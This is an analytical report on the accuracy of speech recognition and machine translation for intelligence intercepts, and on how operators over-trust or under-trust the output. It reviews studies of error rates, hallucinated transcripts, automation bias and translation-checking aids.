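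Developers report better results on their own tests. *Sada-ASR* (Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues, 2026) describes a recogniser that EchoNova built for customer-service calls. On 120 hours of standard Arabic and eight dialects, it had a word error rate of 11.7%, against 13.5% for Microsoft's system, the strongest of its eleven competitors. EchoNova's system averaged 17.2% on six public test sets and 25.0% on Lebanese speech. If these figures hold up outside the company, the best systems now get most words right in many dialects. But callers want the company to understand them, so they are likely to speak more clearly than people who are talking to a friend or who suspect that someone is listening.

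Some of the dialect errors are only differences in spelling. Arabic dialects have no fixed written form, and EchoNova's recogniser lost points on Lebanese mostly because it wrote Lebanese words in their standard forms, which a translator could still understand. *Almieyar* (2026), a test in which speakers of Arabic dialects described pictures, also found systems that got many words wrong but most of the letters right. Their errors mainly affected weak letters and short grammatical elements. Errors this small can still reverse a sentence's meaning, because Egyptian Arabic negates many verbs with a short prefix and a single-consonant suffix, and losing both turns "he didn't come" into "he came".

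Telephone speech is hard to transcribe accurately, even for people. Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft tested this in English in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016). Professional transcribers had an error rate of 5.9% when strangers discussed a set topic on the phone, and 11.3% when friends and relatives talked about whatever they liked. Microsoft's software did about equally well, at 5.8% and 11.0%. Software has improved since then, but intercepted callers usually resemble the second group, because they know each other and leave much unsaid. None of the recent speech tests above used tapped calls or military radio, and none covered Persian, Russian or Ukrainian speech.

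Even a word error rate of 10% leaves many sentences with a mistake. If each word had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, only about 35% of ten-word sentences would have no errors (0.9^10). Real errors cluster in noisy stretches, so more sentences than that have no errors, but the others may contain several each.

### Invented passages

In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues counted invented phrases and sentences separately from misheard words. In 2023 they ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) and a control group without it.

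Roughly 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences with no basis in the audio. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group, and it was higher for people who paused for longer. The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful. Some added violence to an innocent remark, some gave people false names, relationships or illnesses, and others imitated an authority such as a news presenter. The interviews were in English and in quiet surroundings, so the rate could be higher on a bad line with long silences. The 1% figure applies to software from 2023 and may not hold for today's.

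Later models still invent text. When the WMT organisers transcribed their YouTube clips with a newer version of Whisper in 2025, it sometimes hallucinated, so they went back to the previous version for those clips. Neither this case nor the *HalluAudio* tests of 2026 give a rate for ordinary conversation to compare with Koenecke's 1%. The rate probably depends on the type of system as well as its age, since the two recognisers that Sayed and colleagues tested rarely invented fluent text.

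### What the tests leave out

Intercepts contain much that these tests cover only partly or not at all. Error rates now exist for dialect, at least for Arabic. For slang, the nearest evidence is the social media part of WMT, which uses Mastodon posts. The best system for Russian scored 83.7 on it, about the same as on news, although the organisers say that leading systems still struggle with non-standard language. However, the slang in an intercept may be known to only a dozen people, whereas Mastodon posts are written for strangers to read. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes a paper on generating artificial slang for tests and another on a test set for refusals and hallucinations by large language models.

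The WMT organisers mention the problem of conversations that switch between languages but do not score it separately, because they consider it infeasible to test every such phenomenon on its own. Their results count wrong names, wrong numbers and lost negations as errors, but the published totals combine these with every other kind of error, so readers cannot tell whether a system confuses "fifteen" and "fifty" once in a hundred times or once in ten thousand.

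How well a system translates code words can be measured if the unit already knows them. Cohere's team gave 16 systems texts and a glossary of terms with their required translations. The best, Google's Gemma 4, used the required term 92% of the time, and Google Translate did so 38% of the time. A unit that knows that "the tractor" means a rocket launcher could put that in a glossary and expect a good system to apply it most of the time. The test checked only whether the required term appeared, so the rest of the sentence may still be wrong.

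Error rates compare the output with what the speaker said, so they give no information about what he meant or whether it was true. A correct translation of "The tractor arrives on Friday" would get full marks in any of these tests, but it could still mislead a unit that doesn't know "tractor" is a code word. An accurate translation of a lie that a speaker tells because he expects someone to be listening would also get full marks.

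### From one step to the whole chain

Most published figures cover only one step, so an operator has to multiply them to estimate the result for the whole chain. If speech recognition, translation and summarising each preserve a message's decisive fact (such as a meeting date) 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the fact survives all three steps in about 86% of messages (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95).

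One message in seven therefore loses its decisive fact, although each step looks reliable on its own. In a file of 20 such messages, an analyst can expect about three to be wrong, and the chance that all 20 are right is below 5%.

Correlation between the errors changes this result less than one might expect. If each of the three steps fails on the same 5% of messages, for example because the line was bad, the fact survives in 95% of cases. If no two steps ever fail on the same message, it survives in 85%. The 86% estimate, which assumes the errors are independent, is close to the lower limit and therefore fairly pessimistic. Finding where a particular system lies in this range requires comparing its final text with the original recordings, because the separate error rates don't show how often the steps fail on the same messages.

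### How a unit can measure its own error rate

A unit can make that comparison on a sample of its own intercepts. It first defines an error, for example as a difference from the original that would have changed the operator's decision. It then draws messages at random from everything the software has processed, including those the operator discarded. A language analyst listens to each recording and writes down what was said before looking at the machine output, because seeing the output first might influence what the analyst hears. The analyst then compares the two versions.

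A clean sample does not prove that the software makes no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no error in *n* randomly chosen messages is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If software gets 1% of messages wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. That chance is smaller if the error rate is higher. When a sample of 300 contains no errors, statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most about 1%, though it may be much lower.

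If an analyst checks a sample of messages and finds no errors, the highest plausible error rate is roughly three divided by the number of messages checked. After thirty clean messages, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, which is weak support for an arrest. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the unit would need about 3,000 clean messages. If the analyst finds six errors in 300 messages, the estimated rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.7% and 4.3%.

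The error rate applies only to the kind of material in the sample. If all 300 messages came from five people in one town, the rate may not hold for a sixth person with another accent. A new version of the software, a different radio network or a group that switches to another dialect also makes the old figure unreliable. A unit that handles both text messages and phone calls should sample them separately, because a combined rate might not be accurate for either.

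### Why a low average can hide the errors that matter

Suppose a unit processes 10,000 messages a month, of which 20 really mention weapons. The software preserves 18 of these mentions and loses two. It also produces a false mention of weapons in 0.5% of the other messages, or about 50. These 52 relevant errors give an error rate of about 0.5%, which most managers would consider excellent.

The operator who searches for weapons sees an error rate far above the average. The search returns 68 messages, and in 50 of them (74%) nobody mentioned a weapon. Real mentions are so rare that even a small share of errors among the thousands of harmless messages outnumbers them. The average rate was correct, but the operator acts on the alarming messages, where the software's mistakes are heavily concentrated.

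A random sample of all messages would hardly reveal this. In 300 messages, the language analyst would find one or two errors on average, and more often than not the sample would contain no real mention of weapons. The unit learns more by separately sampling the messages that would lead to action. Checking twenty of the 68 search results would be enough to show that most are false.

The two lost mentions are harder to find because they are among 9,932 messages that look harmless. A random sample of 300 of these would have about a 6% chance of including either one. The unit can instead estimate how many warnings the software loses by having native speakers record realistic ones over the same kind of line, with the same slang and background noise. It can then count how many are still recognisable in the output. These recordings will not include any slang or code words the unit has not yet learned.

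## Do people trust machine output by the right amount?

A measured error rate helps only if operators base their trust on it, and in experiments people often base their trust on something else. Readers of translations notice bad English more readily than wrong meaning. Some people give up a correct judgement because a machine contradicts it, while others ignore machines that are right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance across many kinds of AI assistance. Few of these experiments involved soldiers or analysts, and even fewer involved translation, so how far they apply to intercepts depends on the task in each.

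### How readers of translations adjust their trust

Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, ran a pilot study in which 89 American adults read five machine-translated news passages. After each one, they rated their trust in that translation and in the system as a whole, then read a human translation of the same passage and reported whether it had changed their minds. The first, second, third and fifth machine translations were good and were the same for everyone. For the fourth, 29 people saw a good translation, 32 saw a clumsy one, and 28 saw a misleading one that read well but had the wrong meaning.

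Martindale and Carpuat expected the misleading translation to reduce trust in the system the most. In an earlier experiment on face recognition, people had lost more trust in a computer after accepting a wrong suggestion than after rejecting one. To make sure that the misleading passage had misled people, Martindale and Carpuat asked a comprehension question before showing the human translation, and counted only those who had misunderstood the passage.

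The clumsy translation reduced trust in the system much more than the misleading one did. Average trust fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation, then recovered as soon as people saw another good one. After the misleading translation, it fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw only good translations. Trust in the misleading passage did not fall even when people could compare it with the human translation (3.00 before, 3.11 after).

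The pilot used only one passage of each kind, and the clumsy one was so hard to follow that half of the otherwise attentive readers got its meaning wrong, so it was reasonable to lose trust after reading it. The researchers also did not check whether people understood the human translation, so some may never have noticed that the machine translation had misled them. An operator could miss an error in the same way if he skims a linguist's version that arrives days after he acted.

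In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 452 visitors at a language museum in Washington, of whom 63 knew no Spanish, 353 knew some and 36 knew it well. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. They read four of her messages, each in Spanish with an English translation. For each message, they judged whether the translation looked correct, chose which of two pictures matched the place she described, and rated their confidence in that choice. They then learned whether they had picked the right picture.

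The first and last translations were correct, and the middle two contained errors. One group of visitors got clumsy English that still pointed to the right picture, such as "a bristle instrument" for a stringed instrument. Another group got wrong translations that did not affect the choice of picture, and a third got wrong translations that did. In the original of one message for the third group, the woman had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which described the floor near a lift. The English replaced "stepped on" with "write", which pointed to a wall of sticky notes.

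Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every kind of error and chose equally well whether or not the translation was right. Those with some Spanish noticed the clumsy English but not the wrong meanings, and they chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading. Those with no Spanish also chose wrongly more often when it was misleading, and they did not rate the clumsy translations lower than the correct ones. The clumsiness was visible without any Spanish, since English speakers who checked the material beforehand had spotted it. However, the group with no Spanish had only 63 people, so the study may have missed a modest ability to notice it.

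This is discouraging for an officer who hopes that the little Persian he learned on a posting will protect him. A beginner probably gets more help from a Spanish original than from a Persian one, because Spanish shares an alphabet and many words with English.

The visitors' confidence did not depend on whether the translation was right. A supervisor who asks how sure an operator is may therefore learn little about whether the software has misled the operator. Xiao and colleagues conclude that visitors without Spanish relied on bad translations mainly because they did not know what else to do. Visitors whose translations had led them to the wrong picture were more likely to say they had compared the English with the Spanish, but comparing the two did not help those who could not read Spanish.

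At the end, visitors rated on a five-point scale how willing they would be to use the system again. The average was 3.00 after harmless mistranslations, 2.90 after misleading ones and 2.81 after clumsy ones. The differences are small, but all except the one between misleading and clumsy translations are statistically significant. Unlike in the 2018 pilot, wrong meanings reduced trust somewhat, probably because the researchers told visitors immediately when they had chosen wrongly. Operators rarely get such clear feedback, so wrong meanings are less likely to reduce their trust, as in the pilot.

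Some professionals adjust their use of translation software to the stakes instead of trying to judge each translation. For *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation*, Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 American clinicians, who mostly treated the software as a last resort. They were more likely to use Google Translate to take a patient's medical history than to obtain consent, for which they called an interpreter. A kidney specialist explained, "Nobody would back me up for the Google Translate." A surgeon used it only for Spanish, because she could read the result. This is a sensible way to limit harm, but it depends on an interpreter being available and on the clinician recognising which conversations are risky.

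### Civilians, cadets and officers

Most experiments on automation bias in a military setting use pictures. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, participants saw ten more aircraft for seven or ten seconds each, with some features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or switch. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

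Participants switched in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. A switch is not necessarily a mistake, and many participants had good reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, they had identified an average of only 2.65 out of five aircraft, hardly better than guessing.

After advice from the AI, people with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch answers, at a predicted rate of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this peak as overconfidence among beginners. Their results on accuracy are more useful here because they distinguish good switches from bad ones. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected an error rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

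Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the most telling rounds, the AI gave wrong advice about an aircraft that participants could identify for themselves. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that civilians changed their answer to match this advice 18.2% of the time, compared with 8.3% for cadets.

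The researchers suggest that military training made the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the civilians. The statistical model adjusts for this, but not for the civilians coming from nine countries and taking the survey three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates the problem. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and about 44% of all rounds included AI advice, so the 236 cadets had about 520 easy rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44). The paper's percentage for cadets uses 516 trials, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

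Reading an intercept differs from this task in ways that probably make over-reliance worse. The participants looked at the aircraft before they got the machine's advice, so they could notice a disagreement. An operator who doesn't know Persian has no interpretation of his own to compare with the machine's. The aircraft task also had only two possible answers, whereas any word in a translated call can be wrong. The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time. A translation system worth using is right far more often, so its users have better reason to trust it and less practice in doubting it.

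The evidence on senior officers concerns their attitudes. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions, varying the systems' features to see which ones affected trust. Officers trusted a system more if it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise, left some control to humans and came under international oversight. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. The survey shows that officers can state sensible conditions for trust when they have time to think, but it didn't test whether they would apply those conditions to an urgent translated message.

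Martindale and Carpuat's later experiment with Persian comments comes closest to testing working analysts. Its task is much closer to reading an intercept than identifying aircraft is, but twelve participants are too few to show how trust varies with rank, workload or experience.

### Pressure, early errors and long runs of correct output

People rely on machine advice more when conditions are difficult. Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave participants less time and hid more features, so the result does not show which mattered more. An operator with a few minutes to act on a translated warning faces both time pressure and missing information.

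A heavy workload has a similar effect. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, in which complacency about automation grew when people had several tasks at once. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites the same review for the explanation that people pay less attention to whatever the automation is handling. An analyst who follows a live radio channel while machine summaries of phone calls arrive on another screen will probably examine the summaries least closely when the radio is busiest. That may also be when a commander most wants to know what the callers are planning.

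*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) describes how a flawed AI can lead several operators into the same error and leave them "confidently incorrect". Methods that combine a team's judgements often give more weight to confident members, and these methods fail if the confidence came from the software. If three analysts read the same mistranslation of a call and agree that it mentions a bomb, their agreement is not additional evidence that the caller mentioned one.

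Early errors can make people trust a tool too little. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites research by Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after watching both make the same mistake. An operator who sees an absurd translation in the first week with a new tool may therefore dismiss the tool for longer than its record justifies. But in the 2018 pilot, trust recovered after a single good translation, though those readers faced no consequences such as having to explain a failed raid to a superior.

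Lushenko found only limited differences in how much officers of different ranks trust AI. He notes that people sometimes come to trust AI by watching others use it, and that military leaders set the norms their subordinates follow. If a commander routinely acts on machine summaries without asking who checked them, a junior analyst may assume the summaries are reliable, even though the commander may know no more about their accuracy than the analyst.

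Long runs of correct output reduce vigilance because checks rarely find errors. Suppose a language analyst needs five minutes to compare a message with its recording. If one message in ten is wrong, the analyst finds an error for every 50 minutes of checking. If one in 200 is wrong, it takes nearly 17 hours. Checks can lapse even if neither the operator who requests them nor the analyst who does them is lazy, because both can see that nearly every check changes nothing and that other work is waiting.

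A rare error can still be serious. Deng and colleagues describe a test of Google Translate on discharge instructions from an emergency department. Most of the translations were acceptable, but an instruction to hold off taking a kidney medicine until the patient had spoken to his doctor became, in Chinese, an instruction to keep taking it. A nurse who had seen many good translations would have had little reason to question that one. Deng and colleagues also warn that users may not lower their trust when they move from a language the software handles well to one it handles badly. A unit used to good translations of Russian news runs the same risk when it is assigned Iraqi phone calls.

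### Do more accurate systems make over-reliance worse?

The evidence suggests people catch a smaller share of errors when a system makes fewer of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made errors by relying on automation significantly more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* cites an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people with no aid.

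Users can catch a smaller share of a system's errors and still be misled less often, if the system makes fewer errors. Suppose an old system gets 10% of messages wrong and its wary users catch half of the errors, so 5% of messages mislead them. A new system gets 2% wrong, and its users trust it so much that they catch none of the errors, so 2% of messages mislead them. The unit is better off even though its users are less vigilant, so an agency would be making a mistake if it kept the worse system to keep its staff alert.

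The result changes if the agency also relaxes its procedures. Suppose language analysts used to check the old system's output before anyone acted on it and caught 90% of its errors, so that only 1% of messages were both wrong and undetected. If the agency decides the new system is good enough to do without these checks, the figure doubles to 2%. The danger comes less from the improved accuracy itself than from the safeguards people drop because of it.

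*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) argues that a better system can even lower the accuracy of the person and machine together. This could happen to a detective who uses location data and custody records to work out which of two brothers made a call, and is right 85% of the time. Software that identifies the speaker from the transcript is right 70% of the time, so he ignores it. The next version is right 80% of the time and gives convincing explanations, so he starts to accept all its answers. His accuracy falls to 80%, although the software has improved and he knows as much as before.

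*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* and Lushenko both cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Some individual studies have found large gains. According to the first paper, the result depends on how much the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's and on how the person combines the two. A person who treats the AI's evidence as independent when both draw on the same evidence counts that evidence twice.

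By this argument, operators and translation software should work well together, because each contributes something the other lacks. The software translates the language, and the operator knows the people and the place. That advantage shrinks if the prompt already contains the operator's suspicions.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows how people lose the benefit of their own judgement. The experiment included 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. When people saw the model's two best answers, they did much better on the questions it had got right. On the questions it had got wrong, where human correction was most needed, they did not meaningfully improve, and they adopted a wrong answer from the model more often than not.

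### When operators ignore output that is right

Two American air defence cases show people trusting a machine too much and too little. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these partly to the system misidentifying aircraft and partly to a practice of leaving it on its automatic settings. In 1988, the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that in favour of their own wrong judgement. Stress can therefore make people hold on to what they already fear instead of deferring to the machine.

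People can also reject correct machine translations of intercepts. A frightened platoon leader might dismiss a translated radio message that correctly identifies the men approaching a checkpoint as farmers, because he expects an attack. A commander who has stopped believing the software after two false alarms might ignore a correct warning of an ambush.

False alarms are a common cause of under-reliance. In the earlier example of a search for weapons, 50 of the 68 results were false, and an operator who has read through dozens of these may well start to skip the rest, including some of the 18 real ones. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* describes tired operators who ignore a display after too many false alarms. An operator with calibrated trust would base each decision on how likely the result is to be correct. A chance of about one in four that a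 message mentions weapons is far too low to justify a raid, but high enough to justify asking a language analyst to listen.

Organisations may also encourage under-reliance without intending to. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blamed others less for harm caused by inaction than for equal harm caused by action. An officer who raids the wrong house because of a mistranslation will have to explain himself, while one who ignored a correct translation can say it was an unverified machine translation. If his superiors accept that excuse every time, he has little reason to take the next warning seriously.

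Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that American service members questioned the merits of working with AI in an imagined war against a near-equal power. The cadets at West Point were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits than civilians their age, but more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people. Neither attitude is wrong in itself, but a unit that refuses to use the best systems even on written news loses a lot of information for little extra safety.

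### Can training, confidence scores or prior commitment help?

The evidence on whether training reduces over-reliance is mixed. The West Point results fit the view that it does, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that complacency affects experts as well as novices and resists training and instruction. The two may be compatible, because the cadets identified ten aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes, which is too short for complacency to develop. Somebody who has learned about the limits of AI may do well in such a test and still stop checking after six months of good translations.

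Training operators on a particular system's faults looks more promising than teaching them about AI in general. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research from 2019 in which teams did better when people understood an AI's strengths and weaknesses, even though the AI had not improved. Xiao and colleagues suggest exercises like their museum task, in which people make a decision and then find out that the translation misled them, in a setting where the mistake does no harm. Their visitors became slightly less willing to use the system again after such errors. But trusting every translation a little less does not make an operator better calibrated, and the study did not test whether visitors also became better at telling good translations from bad ones.

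Showing the system's confidence can help only if that confidence is accurate. *AI, Take the Wheel* notes that a high score can raise people's trust, while explanations sometimes fail to help people trust the system by the right amount. Deng and colleagues point out that extra information can increase trust just by being there, even when it suggests that the output is wrong.

In the aircraft experiments, cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made little difference to civilians of the same age. Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favour, since a well-tested system normally deserves more trust. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An operator who responds as the cadets did will trust a system by the right amount only if it was tested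 on the kind of material he works with.

The effect of explanations depends on how easily people can check them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites one study in which explanations increased over-reliance and another in which they reduced it, but only when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. A note that a Persian word can mean "who" or "when" gives an operator something to ask a linguist about. A paragraph of reasoning about Persian grammar doesn't help him, because he can't tell whether it is right.

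*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before they see it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show the same sign of over-reliance. But answering first doesn't remove the problem. In the aircraft experiments, everyone answered before receiving advice, and the young civilians still gave in to wrong advice 18.2% of the time on aircraft they could check.

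This remedy needs adapting for intercepts, because an operator cannot translate the call himself before reading the machine's version. Before opening the translation, he could instead write down what the location data and earlier reports suggest, how likely he thinks an attack is, and what the caller would have to say to change his mind. This would make it harder for him to read a vague sentence as the confirmation he wanted, though it would not reveal a mistranslation. Xiao and colleagues think it is worth trying to make users of machine translation stop and assess the output in some way like this, but they note that nobody has yet settled how to design it.

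Regular forced reviews deal with the loss of vigilance more directly. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* proposes that a system which handles some alerts automatically should record them and periodically make a person review a sample. The paper is about cyber defence and offers this as a design requirement, not a tested remedy. For intercepts, the random samples a unit checks to measure its error rate could serve the same purpose if operators see the results. Operators would then learn about correct warnings they had ignored and wrong translations they had believed.

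## Which checks help a reader who does not know the language?

When an operator cannot read Persian, software can provide a second English translation, mark doubtful words, explain in English what may be wrong, translate the output back into Persian, or score the translation's quality. A check is useful only if it leads operators to reject more wrong translations without rejecting many right ones. Researchers have tested all of these checks on people, but only the experiment on second translations used working intelligence analysts who could read the output but not the original.

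### A second translation

The twelve analysts who read one neural translation of each Persian comment were among 26 whom Martindale and Carpuat recruited from a US intelligence agency. All 26 had at least three months' experience of sorting foreign-language documents with machine translation and knew little or no Persian. The other fourteen saw two neural translations of each comment. For half of the tasks, every analyst also saw output from Motrans, the old rule-based program.

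The 61 comments came from Iranian news sites and concerned either the war in Ukraine or the armed groups Hezbollah and ISIS. Analysts marked whether each comment was relevant and, if so, whom it was about and whether the writer's attitude was positive or negative. Two Persian language analysts supplied the correct answers. Afterwards, 42% of the participants rated the tasks about as hard as their normal sorting work, and 42% rated them harder.

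If two fluent translations differ in meaning, the reader learns that at least one is wrong. A second translation can also give him more reason to believe a clumsy one, if the two agree. In the invented call about a visitor, one system might print "Who is coming?" and the other "When is he coming?" The operator still wouldn't know which was right, but he would know what to ask a language analyst.

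A second machine translation helps only if the two systems make different mistakes. Martindale and Carpuat wanted two systems with substantially different training data, because such systems are unlikely to produce the same hallucination. The first translation came from NLLB-200, a free model that covers 200 languages, and the second from SYSTRAN, a commercial program that US government offices have long used.

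They report their results as odds. Odds of 3 to 1 mean three right judgements for every wrong one, or 75% right. The table shows the researchers' statistical estimates of how an analyst who has those odds of judging relevance correctly with one neural translation would do with more output.

| Output on the screen | Odds of a correct relevance judgement | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| One neural translation | 3 to 1 | 75% |
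| One neural translation and Motrans | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| Two neural translations | 6.8 to 1 | 87% |
| Two neural translations and Motrans | 5.3 to 1 | 84% |

The second neural translation multiplied the odds by 2.26. This estimate is rough because there were so few analysts, and its 95% confidence interval is 1.37 to 3.74. For the analyst in the table, that interval corresponds to a rise from 75% to between 80% and 92%.

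Martindale and Carpuat had thought that Motrans might break the tie when two neural translations disagreed. The results don't support that, since analysts who saw all three did no better than those who saw only the two neural ones. Their odds were lower, at 5.3 to 1 rather than 6.8 to 1, but the difference may well be chance. It is clearer that the two gains did not combine, since that would have raised the odds to 10.2 to 1.

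Motrans helped analysts work out whom a comment was about, multiplying their odds of getting it right by 1.74 (interval 1.20 to 2.51). A second neural translation may have helped about as much, but its interval (0.72 to 3.63) is too wide to tell. Six analysts mentioned using Motrans to find key words. One said they looked up a word's literal translation there and "then plugged [it] into the right spot of the neural translations."

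Ratings by the Persian language analysts help explain why such an old program was still useful. The analysts graded all three systems' translations of 556 comments, from which the researchers later drew the 61. Only 11% of Motrans's translations were too bad for a reader to judge reliably even whether the comment was relevant, compared with 13% for SYSTRAN and 17% for NLLB-200, though Motrans also produced the fewest good translations. Motrans cannot hallucinate or drop a passage, so it tends to keep the subject of a comment even when it garbles the writer's opinion of it.

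Neither addition measurably improved judgements of the writer's attitude. With one neural translation, analysts judged the attitude correctly in 72.5% of cases when the translation conveyed the essentials and 67.7% when it was potentially misleading. An operator needs to make a similar judgement before direct action, such as whether a caller approves of an attack or is complaining about it.

Two neural translations also made analysts more confident, multiplying the odds of a higher confidence rating by 2.86 (interval 1.10 to 7.47). Martindale and Carpuat do not think this was overconfidence, because confident analysts were still right more often. Higher confidence went with roughly triple the odds of a correct answer about relevance (3.24) and about the subject (3.26), and nearly quadruple the odds for attitude (3.75). In the paper's table for the subject, the 3.26 appears beside the combination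 of translations instead of confidence, apparently because two rows are swapped.

That argument is not quite sufficient, because people can be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong and still be overconfident in both cases. Analysts with two translations were surer of their answers overall, but they were not measurably better at judging attitude. A second translation gives an operator good reason to feel surer about whether the message matters, but less reason to feel surer about what the speaker meant.

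The gain on ordinary material may also be smaller. The researchers deliberately chose comments so that each task had at least two on which NLLB-200 was potentially misleading but SYSTRAN got the gist, and at least two on which NLLB-200 was potentially misleading but Motrans got the gist. They needed such cases to test whether a second translation would help readers, but including them guaranteed that there would be errors for it to correct. In the full set of 556 comments, 49% of NLLB-200's translations and 41% of SYSTRAN's were potentially misleading. If today's systems make fewer errors on such comments, a second translation will have fewer to correct.

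Analysts liked having more than one translation. Fewer than half felt safe that they would get the right information from any single system, while 65% did with two neural translations and 73% with a neural translation and one from Motrans. The pair that made the most analysts feel safe did not improve relevance judgements the most, so an agency should not choose a display by asking its staff which they prefer.

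Martindale and Carpuat recommend showing two translations side by side wherever analysts sort documents this way. They prepared theirs before large language models were available, and suggest that a single model could now produce several translations of the same text. That would be cheaper than running two systems, but the translations may all contain the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they are correct. They also warn that long texts in adjacent boxes, unlike the short comments in the experiment, may be too hard to compare, which could cancel the benefit.

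### Checks for people who can read the original

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four other checks, using answers from 72 people in the United States who spoke English and little or no Spanish. Each participant read 20 English sentences of COVID-19 guidance, each with a Spanish translation, and decided whether the translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual person to review it first. Half of the translations were good enough to share. Participants made each decision once without help and then again with one of the four checks.

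The first group saw *error highlights*. Software coloured the Spanish words it flagged as errors, with different colours for minor, major and critical ones. The second group read an *explanation*, in which the language model Llama 3 assessed the translation in one or two English sentences. The third group saw a *back-translation* of the Spanish into English by Google Translate.

The fourth group saw a *question-and-answer table*. Llama 3 wrote two or three questions about the English original, such as what symptoms some patients have. It then answered each question twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. Matching answers appeared in orange and differing ones in blue. If the original mentioned mild symptoms and the Spanish translation called them severe, the two answers would appear side by side in blue.

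The table below shows how often participants decided correctly. The last two columns give their results with the check, separately for good and bad translations.

| Check | All, without the check | All, with the check | Good translations | Bad translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
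| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% |

Every check except the highlights brought a statistically significant improvement. Users of the question-and-answer table had the best final result, but they were already ahead before they saw it. Accuracy rose by 11.3 percentage points with back-translation and by 10.6 with the table, and the two groups' final results did not differ significantly.

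Participants recognised good translations more easily than bad ones. Without any check, they accepted 73% of the good translations and rejected 51% of the bad ones, the latter no better than chance. Even users of the question-and-answer table accepted nearly a third of the bad ones.

The ranking of the checks changes for an operator who mainly fears a wrong translation. Readers of explanations rejected 68.1% of the bad translations, about the same share as users of the question-and-answer table and a larger share than users of back-translations. They scored lower overall because they often rejected good translations too. In 13.3% of cases, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one after reading the explanation, compared with 7% to 8% for back-translations and the table. Participants still rated the explanations as just as helpful as the other two checks.

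Real machine errors may be harder to catch by back-translation than the errors planted in this study. The researchers made the bad translations by altering human ones, mostly by changing or leaving out a piece of information. The rest of the Spanish was sound, so Google Translate could translate the error back into clear English. A machine translation may be clumsy or ambiguous throughout, and its back-translation would then show differences that don't matter and might hide one that does.

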